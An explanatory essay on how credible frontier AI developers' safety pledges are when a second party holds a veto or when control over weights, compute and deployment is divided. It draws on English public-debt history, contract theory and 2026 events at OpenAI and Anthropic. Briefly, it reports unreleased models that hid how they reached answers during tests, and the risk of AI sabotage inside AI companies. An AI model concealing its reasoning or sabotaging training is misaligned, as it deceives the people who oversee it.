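# How credible are AI developers' safety commitments when control is shared or divided?

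## Safety pledges and the controls that can be divided

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. One of the most concrete is in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If a model reaches "High" capability in any of three fields (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement), it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it could give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of such documents by the research nonprofit METR. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" level needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing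 it.

A safety pledge is a developer's public promise to do, or not to do, something to limit the risks of its AI systems. Most frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, have made one. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary text that the archive AGORA reproduces. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Nine of the policies had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had provisions for changing the policy.

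Many of these pledges are what the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, called "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay if it does not. In the primer's main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching, and to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it.

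The problem with if-then commitments is that the company making them also judges whether the condition has been met and whether its response is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it has promised to confirm first that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

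In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was rewriting the framework that contains that threshold, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI described the changes as a tightening of standards, and they may well be, but outsiders who had relied on the 2025 text had no say in them.

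### Why a promise can lose its force

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best for someone when she makes it is no longer best for her when she has to carry it out. A developer that makes a pledge gains the trust of staff, customers and lawmakers early, well before it has to give anything up. By the time a model reaches the threshold in the pledge, the developer has already benefited from that trust and spent the money on training, and a rival may be about to release something similar.

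Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer gains 3 from being believed, that a model has a one in five chance of crossing the threshold, and that the developer would lose 10 by holding such a model back. It then loses 2 on average by keeping the promise, so a binding promise would be worth making. Once a model has crossed the threshold, though, the developer compares the full 10 with whatever it would lose by breaking its word. If that loss is only 4, it releases the model. Outsiders who know these figures can predict the release, so they don't believe the promise, and the developer never gets its 3.

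A pledge is credible when others have reason to expect that its maker will keep it even when doing so becomes disadvantageous. Others make this judgement beforehand, so it is separate from whether the developer actually keeps its word. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that OpenAI acknowledged that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Such restraint is evidence about the company's character and probably makes breaking a later promise more damaging to it, but OpenAI was free to choose otherwise.

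A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that prevents someone from breaking a promise or leaves them worse off if they do. In the example above, it would either raise the 4 above 10 or remove the option to release. The classic case is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens and to ignore him if he begged to be untied, which worked because the crew controlled the knots.

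Many readers thought Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had bound itself in this way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute, notes that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional version of this commitment. The employee who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had always been a misreading to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", because the company had always been able to revise it. He held Anthropic responsible for that misreading. He also thought rigid promises have a drawback, because AI changes quickly and a developer that guesses wrongly about the future may be bound to measures that do little for safety.

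Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains both commitments and forecasts. The company commits to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also expects its protections to keep meeting a stricter standard that it recommends to the whole industry, but says it "cannot make guarantees". If that forecast fails, Anthropic will have been mistaken without having broken its word. The document as a whole is a policy, a standing rule that an organisation sets for its own conduct and can change; Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. A contract differs from all of these because it names another party, who can normally go to court if the promiser fails to perform, while a pledge to the public usually has no such party.

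Law can make some safety commitments binding. In the passage METR quotes, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though each developer still writes its own.

### Weights, deployment and compute

If a pledge is weak because one company controls everything it concerns, an obvious remedy is to give some of that control to others. The company can hand over three things.

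Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without anyone else's permission. The holder can also retrain the model, which can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, as the Carnegie Endowment primer warns, or copy the file and pass it on. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that weights are both information and a tool, and that someone who shares information cannot later take it back. This makes it hard to divide control by sharing weights, because a second party with its own copy can act alone but has no say over what the first party does.

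Deployment means putting a model to use, either within the company (internal deployment) or for customers (external deployment). Whoever controls deployment decides who may use the model and on what terms, and can monitor their use and cut them off. This control works best when the model stays on the controller's servers and users reach it over the internet. Shevlane gives OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example, in which approved users could query the model but never had a copy of it. He adds that developers could hand decisions about access to other organisations, or governments could regulate those decisions.

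A promise about releases to customers does not cover internal use. OpenAI treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Anthropic judges that the near-term danger of sabotage by an AI system is probably greatest within AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors and the evidence that staff use to assess their safety.

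Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Whoever controls it can refuse to start a training run, stop one in progress, or switch off the machines on which a finished model runs. Running a particular model also requires its weights, but of the three, compute gives the most direct control over models that do not exist yet. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen security and alignment first. Anthropic made this decision itself, whereas an outside chip supplier could force a similar delay only if the developer had nowhere else to buy chips.

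Control over deployment is less basic than control over the weights and the compute, because someone who has both of those is restrained by a deployment rule only as long as they choose to follow it.

### Five powers a second party can hold

Developers often share control by giving a second party power over decisions that the developers still carry out, rather than by handing over an object. Anthropic provides several examples. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its shareholders, can elect members of the company's board, and since April 2026 the trust must also approve the outside reviewers Anthropic selects for its risk reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's.

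| Power | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint decision | Take part in a decision that nobody can take alone | Anthropic and its trust must both accept an outside reviewer |
| Veto | Stop an action that others want to take | Amodei's proposal, reported by Mathur, that regulators could block a release, a training run or internal deployment |
| Appointment | Choose or remove the people who decide, without deciding oneself | The trust elects members of Anthropic's board |
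| Inspection | See what a developer does and report on it, without the power to stop it | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| Amendment | Change the rules that give the other parties their powers | OpenAI rewriting its own framework in 2026 |

The first two are similar, but a party to a joint decision helps shape what happens, whereas the holder of a veto can only refuse what others propose. The trust's say over reviewers is a borderline case because Anthropic selects them. The only veto in the table is a proposal for legislation.

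Inspection can deter a developer from breaking a promise, because an evaluator who reports a breach may drive away customers or provoke a regulator, but a developer willing to accept those consequences can still go ahead with the release. Appointing directors works even more slowly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, so it matters a good deal who the directors are. But whoever appoints a director has to trust that person's judgement when a decision is made, and may learn of a bad decision only afterwards.

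The power to amend the rules deserves particular suspicion because whoever holds it can undo the other controls. If a developer gives an outsider a veto but keeps the right to rewrite the terms, it can later remove the veto. Anyone assessing a check on a developer therefore has to ask who can change it, as well as what it allows.

### Shared and divided control

Control is shared when several parties must agree to the same action, such as when a developer and a regulator must both approve a release. It is divided when different parties control different actions. For example, one party might keep the weights while another owns the data centre and a third deals with customers.

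Threshold control is a precise form of shared control in which at least *k* of *n* key holders must agree before a system will act. Any holder can authorize an action alone when *k* = 1, and each has a veto when *k* = *n*. Blocking an action takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, so if two of three keys suffice, one conscientious holder cannot stop the other two.

Divided control restrains a developer only when another party holds something that the release needs and the developer cannot get elsewhere. That party can then block the release. Otherwise, dividing control may make a safety pledge harder to keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes how Anthropic has to work with the partners that serve its models on other platforms so that they follow the same basic rules and run the same misuse filters. Because each partner handles its own part of deployment, a promise that nobody will get dangerous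 help from the model depends on all of them.

People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about what giving up control achieves. Some hold that a second party's veto makes a pledge binding, because the developer can no longer break it alone. Others think only law can make a pledge binding. They expect private checks to fail once enough money is at stake, since the people under those checks can usually replace or rewrite them. A third group thinks that dividing control does harm, because it slows careful developers while careless ones carry on, and because it can lock in rules that later prove wrong.

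## The case that a second party's veto makes pledges binding

The view that a second party's veto makes a pledge binding draws on economists and political thinkers who wrote about house buyers, trading partners and kings. Applying it to AI developers is therefore an argument by analogy.

### Gaining trust by giving up a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that people can gain power over others by giving up some of their own freedom. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If he only says he won't pay more, the seller has little reason to believe him. But he could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can accept $16,000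 or lose the sale.

Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party has good reason to accept, because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer's commitment is therefore only as firm as the third party's unwillingness to bargain. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much. He also imagines institutions whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

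The house buyer limits his own options to get a better deal at the seller's expense, whereas a developer makes a safety pledge to reassure people. Schelling also discusses reassurance, using the example of a company's legal "right" to be sued. This right is useful because it allows the company to make promises. Lenders would hesitate to deal with a company they could not sue.

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguishes credible threats, which are unilateral attempts to get ahead of a rival, from credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship. Both appear mainly where someone has made a specialised investment that they cannot reverse. An engineer who turns down other jobs to join a developer because of its safety pledge has arguably made such an investment, and may want more than the developer's word in return.

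The "hostages" in Williamson's subtitle are things of value that a promiser puts at risk and loses by cheating. A veto instead removes the option to cheat.

A veto is of little use, though, if its holder never wants to use it. Madison's solution in *Federalist No. 51*, his 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, was self-interest: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He wanted the people in each branch of government to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. He also warned that if judges depended on the legislature for their salaries, their independence in every other respect "would be merely nominal". By the same reasoning, someone whose income depends on a developer's sales is a poor choice to hold a veto over its releases.

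A powerful party may benefit from strengthening a weaker one. *Greif Milgrom and Weingast Coordination Commitment and Enforcement*, a set of reading notes, describes a model in which medieval rulers encourage merchants to form guilds because organised merchants make the rulers' promises to traders more credible. Trade increased after guilds formed. But guilds that survived after states could protect merchants without them often used their position to enrich themselves, so a veto holder will not always have an interest in guarding the original promise.

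### Borrowing in England before and after 1688

The best-known historical evidence for the argument comes from North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), which examines English public borrowing around the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Revolution replaced King James II with William and Mary and gave Parliament a permanent role in government.

Before the revolution, the Stuart kings had trouble borrowing because they could change the terms of a loan once they had the money. In 1617, James I raised roughly £100,000 in London at 10 percent for one year. A year later he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent on its own authority, and repaid the principal only in 1628. The courts offered limited protection because the king paid the judges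 and could dismiss them. The Stuarts removed two chief justices who had ruled against the Crown.

The kings didn't take better care of their reputation, even though a king who repays today can borrow again tomorrow. North and Weingast accept that this prospect often keeps rulers honest, but argue that it fails in wartime, because a ruler who may lose his throne this year cares little about the terms on which he could borrow in ten years. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it might similarly care less about its future reputation.

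After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of loans or taxes. Parliament represented people whose wealth the Crown had been taking, so it had a motive to refuse. It also gained the right to audit government spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and he had too little income of his own to govern without Parliament. He also knew that the Crown's opponents had dethroned Charles I and James II.

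Parliament might have started to behave just as the kings had. North and Weingast think that the new arrangements discouraged this, because any new spending required the Crown to propose it, the House of Commons to grant the money and the House of Lords to agree, while independent courts protected private property. Their figures show how borrowing changed:

| Period | Government debt | Interest rate on new loans |
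|---|---|---|
| 1688 | About £1 million | 6–30%, short-term loans only |
| 1693–95 | £8.4 million (1695) | 14% (1693) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54 million (1720) | 5% (1721) |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million (1730) | 3% (1731) |

Government debt grew from 2 or 3 percent of national income to about 40 percent in nine years. A borrower who suddenly wants far more money normally has to pay higher interest. Since the government ended up paying less, North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see default as much less likely. They attribute this to the larger number of "veto players", the people or bodies that must agree before policy can change.

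### Disputes over the English evidence

Several economic historians doubt that the revolution brought interest rates down. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability, and that they moved with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property rights less. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

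Other critics explain the fall in rates without relying on a veto. According to the forum post *1689 Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created*, Gregory Clark found no break in the rates on government debt after 1688 and inferred that creditors' rights had probably been secure long before. Cox's (2012) review of the debate, *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reports Stephan Epstein's view that England was belatedly adopting financial methods that continental states already used.

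If Sussman and Yafeh are right about the timing, a veto could take forty years to make pledges believable. Even if vetoes do work eventually, that is too long for an AI developer that wants people to believe a pledge about its next model.

Cox himself thinks that the revolution mattered and that interest rates are a poor measure of its effects. Charging an untrustworthy borrower a higher rate gives him more to gain by defaulting, so cautious lenders mostly respond by lending less, or for shorter periods. If so, the amount of lending is better evidence than the interest rate. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but by 1715 it had £29.6 million. Rates on long-term loans also fell, from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699.

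This answers the complaint about interest rates well. It is harder to say how much of the new lending came from Parliament's veto, because within a few years of the revolution a major war with France gave the government a reason to borrow, and the founding of the Bank of England gave lenders a new way to organise.

Stasavage's (2002) objection in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* applies more directly to AI developers because it concerns who holds the vetoes. England kept the same basic constitution between 1708 and 1712, but its government became a less credible borrower. In 1708 and 1709 the Whigs, who included many of the government's creditors, controlled the ministry and both houses of Parliament, and the government borrowed at low rates.

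In 1710 the Tories took over the ministry and won a landslide in the Commons. They opposed both a large public debt and the land taxes that paid for it. Bank of England shares fell by 20 percent between July and early November, and the government soon had to pay higher interest on its loans. In 1711 it converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company. Stasavage counts this as a unilateral change to what the government owed its creditors. In his statistical analysis of loans between 1690 and 1730, interest rates were about 2 percentage points lower under full Whig control of Parliament than under full Tory control. He had few loans to work with, so that estimate is rough.

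Stasavage agrees that adding vetoes makes promises more credible on average, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who objects to a change. But he argues that one veto is enough if creditors hold it, and that several may be useless if everyone who holds one would gain from default. In France in 1715, for example, one proposal for limited government was intended to make it easier to repudiate the public debt.

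A veto therefore binds only if at least one holder's interests differ from those of the party that wants to break the promise. That holder may have no direct financial stake in the promise. Financiers made up only 10 to 15 percent of the House of Commons, and most Whigs were landowners who would have paid less tax after a default. Stasavage argues that these landowners protected the creditors in return for support on religion and foreign policy, and that party discipline held the alliance together. In a later book, he credits the Whig Party as much as the constitutional changes for Britain's improved access to finance.

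### Four premises

Together, these writers support the argument that a second party's veto binds a developer to its promise not to do something if the following four premises are all true.

1. The second party can stop the act. An inspection right alone is therefore not enough, and neither is a veto that the other side can ignore. The early Stuart Parliaments had this problem with customs duties, which required their approval. Charles I continued to collect the duties without it.

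2. The second party wants to stop the act. Otherwise it will simply consent. It also has to want this at the moment of decision, when refusing may be expensive for the holder as well as for the developer. Cox gives the example of Parliament's power to cut off the king's money. With an army in the field, using that power could lose the war, so the threat was hard to believe. Parliament eventually found it more practical to force out individual ministers.

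3. The second party knows about the act in time. A veto over deployment doesn't help if its holder learns of internal use, or of weights leaving the company, only afterwards. Schelling observes that nobody can reliably check a promise such as a country's undertaking to stimulate exports "as much as possible". He recommends attaching promises to something observable, even if it is not exactly what the parties care about. A developer might promise not to start a training run above a stated amount of compute, for example, because outsiders can check that more easily than a promise not to build a dangerous model.

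4. The developer cannot remove or bypass the second party. If it can, the veto lasts only until the developer seriously wants to break its word. Queen Anne created twelve new Tory peers in 1712, which helped to end the Whig majority in the House of Lords while leaving the Lords' formal powers untouched. A developer might likewise choose friendlier veto holders, use an amendment power to rewrite their terms, or move a project to a company that the terms don't cover. No contract can anticipate every such move.

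On North and Weingast's account, England after 1688 met all four conditions. Parliament could refuse changes, its members' supporters stood to lose from them, it could audit the accounts, and the king could not easily govern without it. North and Weingast credit the system with balancing power for well over sixty years, but the Crown lost much of its power to restrain Parliament in the second half of the eighteenth century.

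The four conditions also help explain why reformers ask for several reforms at once. A veto holder needs timely information, which an embedded evaluator may supply. It also needs interests that differ from the developer's, which a trust like Anthropic's may have.

### How much each extra veto adds

A simple model, with figures invented for illustration, shows how the number of veto holders interacts with the chance of removing them. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a developer wants to break its pledge. Each of *n* veto holders would independently consent to the breach with probability *q*. If the developer wants to break the pledge, it removes or bypasses the whole check with probability *r*.

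A breach can happen in two ways. With probability *r*, the check is gone and the developer goes ahead. With probability 1 − *r*, the check remains and every holder has to consent to the breach, which happens with probability *q*ⁿ. The chance of a breach is therefore *p*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*ⁿ].

With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4, this gives the following results:

| Number of independent veto holders | Chance of breach if nobody can remove the check (*r* = 0) | Chance of breach if *r* = 0.3 |
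|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 8% | 20.6% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 17.2% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 15% |

If the developer cannot get round its veto holders, three fairly lenient ones reduce the chance of a breach from 50 percent to 3.2 percent. If it has a 30 percent chance of getting round them, the chance of a breach is 17.2 percent, and adding holders can never bring it below 15 percent. Reducing the developer's chance of getting round them to 20 percent would do more, lowering the chance of a breach with three holders to 12.6 percent. A developer that already has two or three independent veto holders should therefore put more effort into making them hard to remove than into finding another.

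These results also depend heavily on the holders being independent. If three holders always agree, they amount to a single holder, and the chance of a breach is 20 percent even when nobody can remove the check. Something like this happened in England whenever one party controlled both houses and the ministry, because the same group of politicians then controlled the constitution's several vetoes. Three veto holders who share the same investors, or who rely on the same evaluator, might also agree nearly always.

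Schelling mentions a related precaution. Employers rotate watchmen and police officers, or assign them in random pairs, which makes them harder to bribe or threaten.

The model treats *r* as fixed, although a larger group might be harder to remove, and *q* as fixed, although holders may become more willing to consent as a release becomes more valuable. It also assumes that the veto does not affect what the developer wants. A developer that expects a refusal might never plan the release. Then *p* would fall, and the check would do more good than the table shows.

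### Promises to act and promises to refrain

The argument so far concerns promises not to do something. A veto preserves the default, which is whatever happens when the parties fail to agree. Stasavage calls this the reversion point. If a developer has promised not to release a dangerous model and needs a second party's consent for any release, a disagreement leaves the model unreleased and the promise intact.

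A promise to act is different because the developer can break it by doing nothing. If a developer promises to spend a tenth of its compute on safety research and never does, the second party has no proposal to veto.

Cox disputes North and Weingast's account of English debt, which he reads as giving Parliament a veto over default. If the taxes set aside for a loan brought in too little, the government would default unless the Crown and Parliament agreed to raise more. Neither could prevent a default with a veto, because the other could cause one by refusing to agree. In Cox's view, Parliament instead gained a veto over new borrowing.

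Adding veto holders can make it harder to keep a promise to act. If three holders must approve spending on safety research, and each independently approves it 90 percent of the time, all three will approve it only about 73 percent of the time.

Whether a veto helps enforce a promise to pause depends on whether training needs consent to continue or to stop. If each stage needs fresh consent, a veto holder can force a pause by withholding it. But if training continues until everyone agrees to stop, a holder who wants to continue can block the pause. In that case, an investor with a veto over major decisions could keep a training run going against the wishes of the developer's managers.

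The parties can deal with this by changing the default. Earlier kings had received customs revenue for life, but Parliament granted it to William III for six months, then another six months, then one year, four years and five years. Cox calculates that the revenue Parliament could let expire was worth about 7 percent of the Crown's annual income early in James II's reign, and about 69 percent early in William and Mary's. Parliament no longer had to do anything to restrain the king, because he had to keep coming back for money.

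The Bank of England similarly changed the default outcome for government debt. Government payments increasingly passed through the Bank, so if the government stopped paying its creditors, the Bank could withhold money from the government. Stasavage argues that creditors then needed to control only one veto instead of all of them, because changing the Bank's privileges required every veto holder's consent. He adds that such a bank would have offered little protection under an absolute monarch, who could have revoked its privileges without anyone else's consent.

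A developer could use both ideas. Its access to part of its compute could expire every few months unless a second party renewed it, so a disagreement would automatically cause a pause. The developer could also hand the promised research compute to an outside group in advance, so that breaking the promise would require taking the compute back. If handing it all over at once seemed too risky, it could do so in instalments. Schelling recommends dividing large promises into small steps because each side then risks little at a time and soon learns whether the other is keeping its word.

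Permission that expires does favor whoever prefers that nothing happens. As Schelling notes, a party that likes the status quo may preserve it just by being unavailable to negotiate. A developer might reasonably ask for a deadline by which the second party must decide, but if missing the deadline counts as consent, the developer again goes ahead by default.

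## The case that private checks give way and only law binds

People who think only law can bind an AI developer doubt that even a well-designed veto would survive once a release is worth billions of dollars. They see a developer as a business like any other, and they think outsiders who spend years studying its charter are neglecting the legislation that could restrain it.

Under law, a court or regulator decides whether a company has complied, and the company can dismiss neither. Law also applies to rivals, so a careful developer gives up less by obeying. Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause fits this argument. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the company said that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026)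 reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for tighter rules while pointing to their own voluntary pauses.

### Who decides what a contract leaves out

The theory behind this view is the economics of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out in 1986 and Hart and John Moore extended in 1990. Nobody can write a contract that states what each party must do in every possible situation, because people cannot foresee every situation and a court may be unable to tell which one has arisen. When something happens that the contract does not cover, someone still has to decide what to do.

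Grossman and Hart call the power to decide in such cases a residual right of control, and define owning an asset as holding that right over it. If a lease doesn't cover solar panels on the roof, the landlord decides whether to install them. Hart and Moore add that an owner can stop other people from using the asset, which gives the owner power over anyone whose work depends on it. A company that owns chips has this power over a researcher who needs them for her experiments.

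Suppose that a developer promises not to release any model above a danger threshold to customers without an outside panel's consent. When a model crosses the threshold, the developer withholds it from customers but uses thousands of copies internally to write code for the next model. The panel objects that the pledge was meant to address this kind of danger. The developer answers, correctly, that the pledge mentions only customers. Since the developer owns the weights and the servers, the copies keep running while the two sides argue.

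The panel can bargain by threatening to refuse the eventual release, but that threat is weak if the developer gets most of the model's value from internal use, or plans to skip the release and sell the next model.

Internal use of models is a current concern at AI companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises a report by the news site Axios, whose sources described unreleased models that, during tests, concealed how they reached their answers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

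The panel could instead insist that anything the pledge does not mention needs its consent. The panel would then hold the residual right, and the developer would need consent for internal use because the pledge does not mention it. Grossman and Hart's theory predicts that this rule could discourage the developer from training models. Suppose the developer spends 5 on training a model that would be worth 8 in internal use. Once the money is spent, the panel consents only on conditions that halve the model's value. The developer gets 4 for its 5, and would not have trained the model if it had foreseen this. That may be a good outcome if the model was dangerous, but the panel would have the same power over harmless models.

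The theory predicts that whoever holds the residual right will prevail, but an outsider could hold it. To conclude that private checks give way, one must also show that developers keep the right, or that those who hold it come to want what the developer wants.

### How a mission gives way to profit

In 2017, Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way this could happen. They called the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time "amoral drift." *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains their argument and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

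The original argument concerns takeovers. Imagine a shareholder with 1,000 of a company's billion shares. The company avoids a harmful line of business, and a bidder who would enter it offers her $10 a share above the market price. If the choice were hers alone, she would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm. But her shares have perhaps one chance in a million of deciding the outcome, so she values her share of the responsibility at about five cents, against a gain of $10,000. She accepts the offer, and so do other decent people in her position. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and enter the harmful business before a bidder can. Hart and Zingales think companies drift into harmful business even without a bidder, because directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value.

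OpenAI and Anthropic both limited shareholders' power, but the *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. It points to "superstakeholders", the employees, suppliers and others to whom a company has given a large stake in its future profits. They can press for profit without holding votes because AI developers rely unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on big technology companies' computing resources. The chapter's example is OpenAI in 2023, when Microsoft and the staff got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive after the nonprofit board dismissed him.

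The chapter predicts that governance tools will keep failing at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It bases this on a crisis at OpenAI, which is limited evidence about Anthropic, and it concedes that Anthropic's ability to hold on to its mission "remains to be seen".

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 made the financial stakes easier to measure. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. If a delayed release cut the share price by 5 percent, the average employee would lose roughly $2.2 million on paper. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who first applied amoral drift to AI companies, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could ally against Anthropic's trustees and neutralise the trustees'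 control.

So far, though, some staff seem to want more caution than their leaders do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes rank-and-file employees who suspect that their leaders care too much about winning the race, and some who want all new training to stop. It draws on Axios's interviews with more than two dozen anonymous sources, who may not be typical, and nobody has yet asked employees to vote on a costly delay. Still, it counts against the assumption that people with equity will always push for profit. An employee who has tens of millions of dollars may also care more about whether the model is safe than about making another million.

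Handing the decision to people with no financial stake has its own problems. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, examine "self-appointed mission guardians" who can override investors. They say that only the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, when Unilever owned it, had tried this before OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One failure is thin evidence, but it suggests that guardians who are independent of investors can still use their power badly.

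### Why powerful people obey written limits

In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson asks why officials who are strong enough to ignore a constitution obey it. The usual answer is that another institution would stop them. A legislature respects people's rights, for example, because a court would strike down a law that violated them. Levinson objects that this doesn't explain why the legislature obeys the court, which has no army.

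Private checks on AI developers face the same regress. A trust can restrain a developer because the company's charter gives the trust powers, and the charter matters because a court would enforce it. Each step works only if the people who could resist decide that resisting is a bad idea.

Levinson considers several reasons why written rules might bind people in power. People may follow a written rule because they expect everyone else to, as drivers keep to one side of the road. A party in power may protect its opponents' rights because it expects to need the same protection later. And once people have built careers and plans around an institution, they will fight to keep it.

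These reasons can support a company's charter as well as a statute, but they usually favour the statute. A developer that quietly amended its own safety policy might lose some goodwill, but one that defied a court would risk its contracts, bank accounts and stock-exchange listing, because so many other people obey courts.

However, law binds a developer only while the government wants the limit enforced, because no stronger party can make the government enforce it. Governments sometimes want limits removed. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) mentions that Anthropic is in a legal battle with the White House, which had demanded that it drop some restrictions on the Defense Department's use of its models.

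### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technology executives accused the company of betraying the public's trust. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that organised the coalition, announced the MisAnthropic Statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

The statement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It says Anthropic warns that this could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

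Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Nate Soares, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, whose movement wants AI built as fast as possible. The National counted at least 80 names at publication, and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* later reported more than 1,000.

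Public evidence supports parts of the charge. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and Mint reports that the company's filing for the share sale describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, possibly giving the company a competitive advantage. The lobbying charge is more open to dispute. Exame notes that Anthropic proposed changes to a California safety bill in 2024 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it. A year later it publicly supported a different California law. The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that Anthropic backs rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

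Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had earlier denied that the February change to its policy was a reversal. At the opening of trading on 19 November, Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as it needed to be confident in their safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He was not answering the signatories, and his promise gave nobody outside the company a way to enforce it.

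Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. The researcher Nathan Lambert, also a critic of Anthropic, thought the text was too strong. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that some organisations agreed in private but would not sign because they feared damaging relationships or losing funding.

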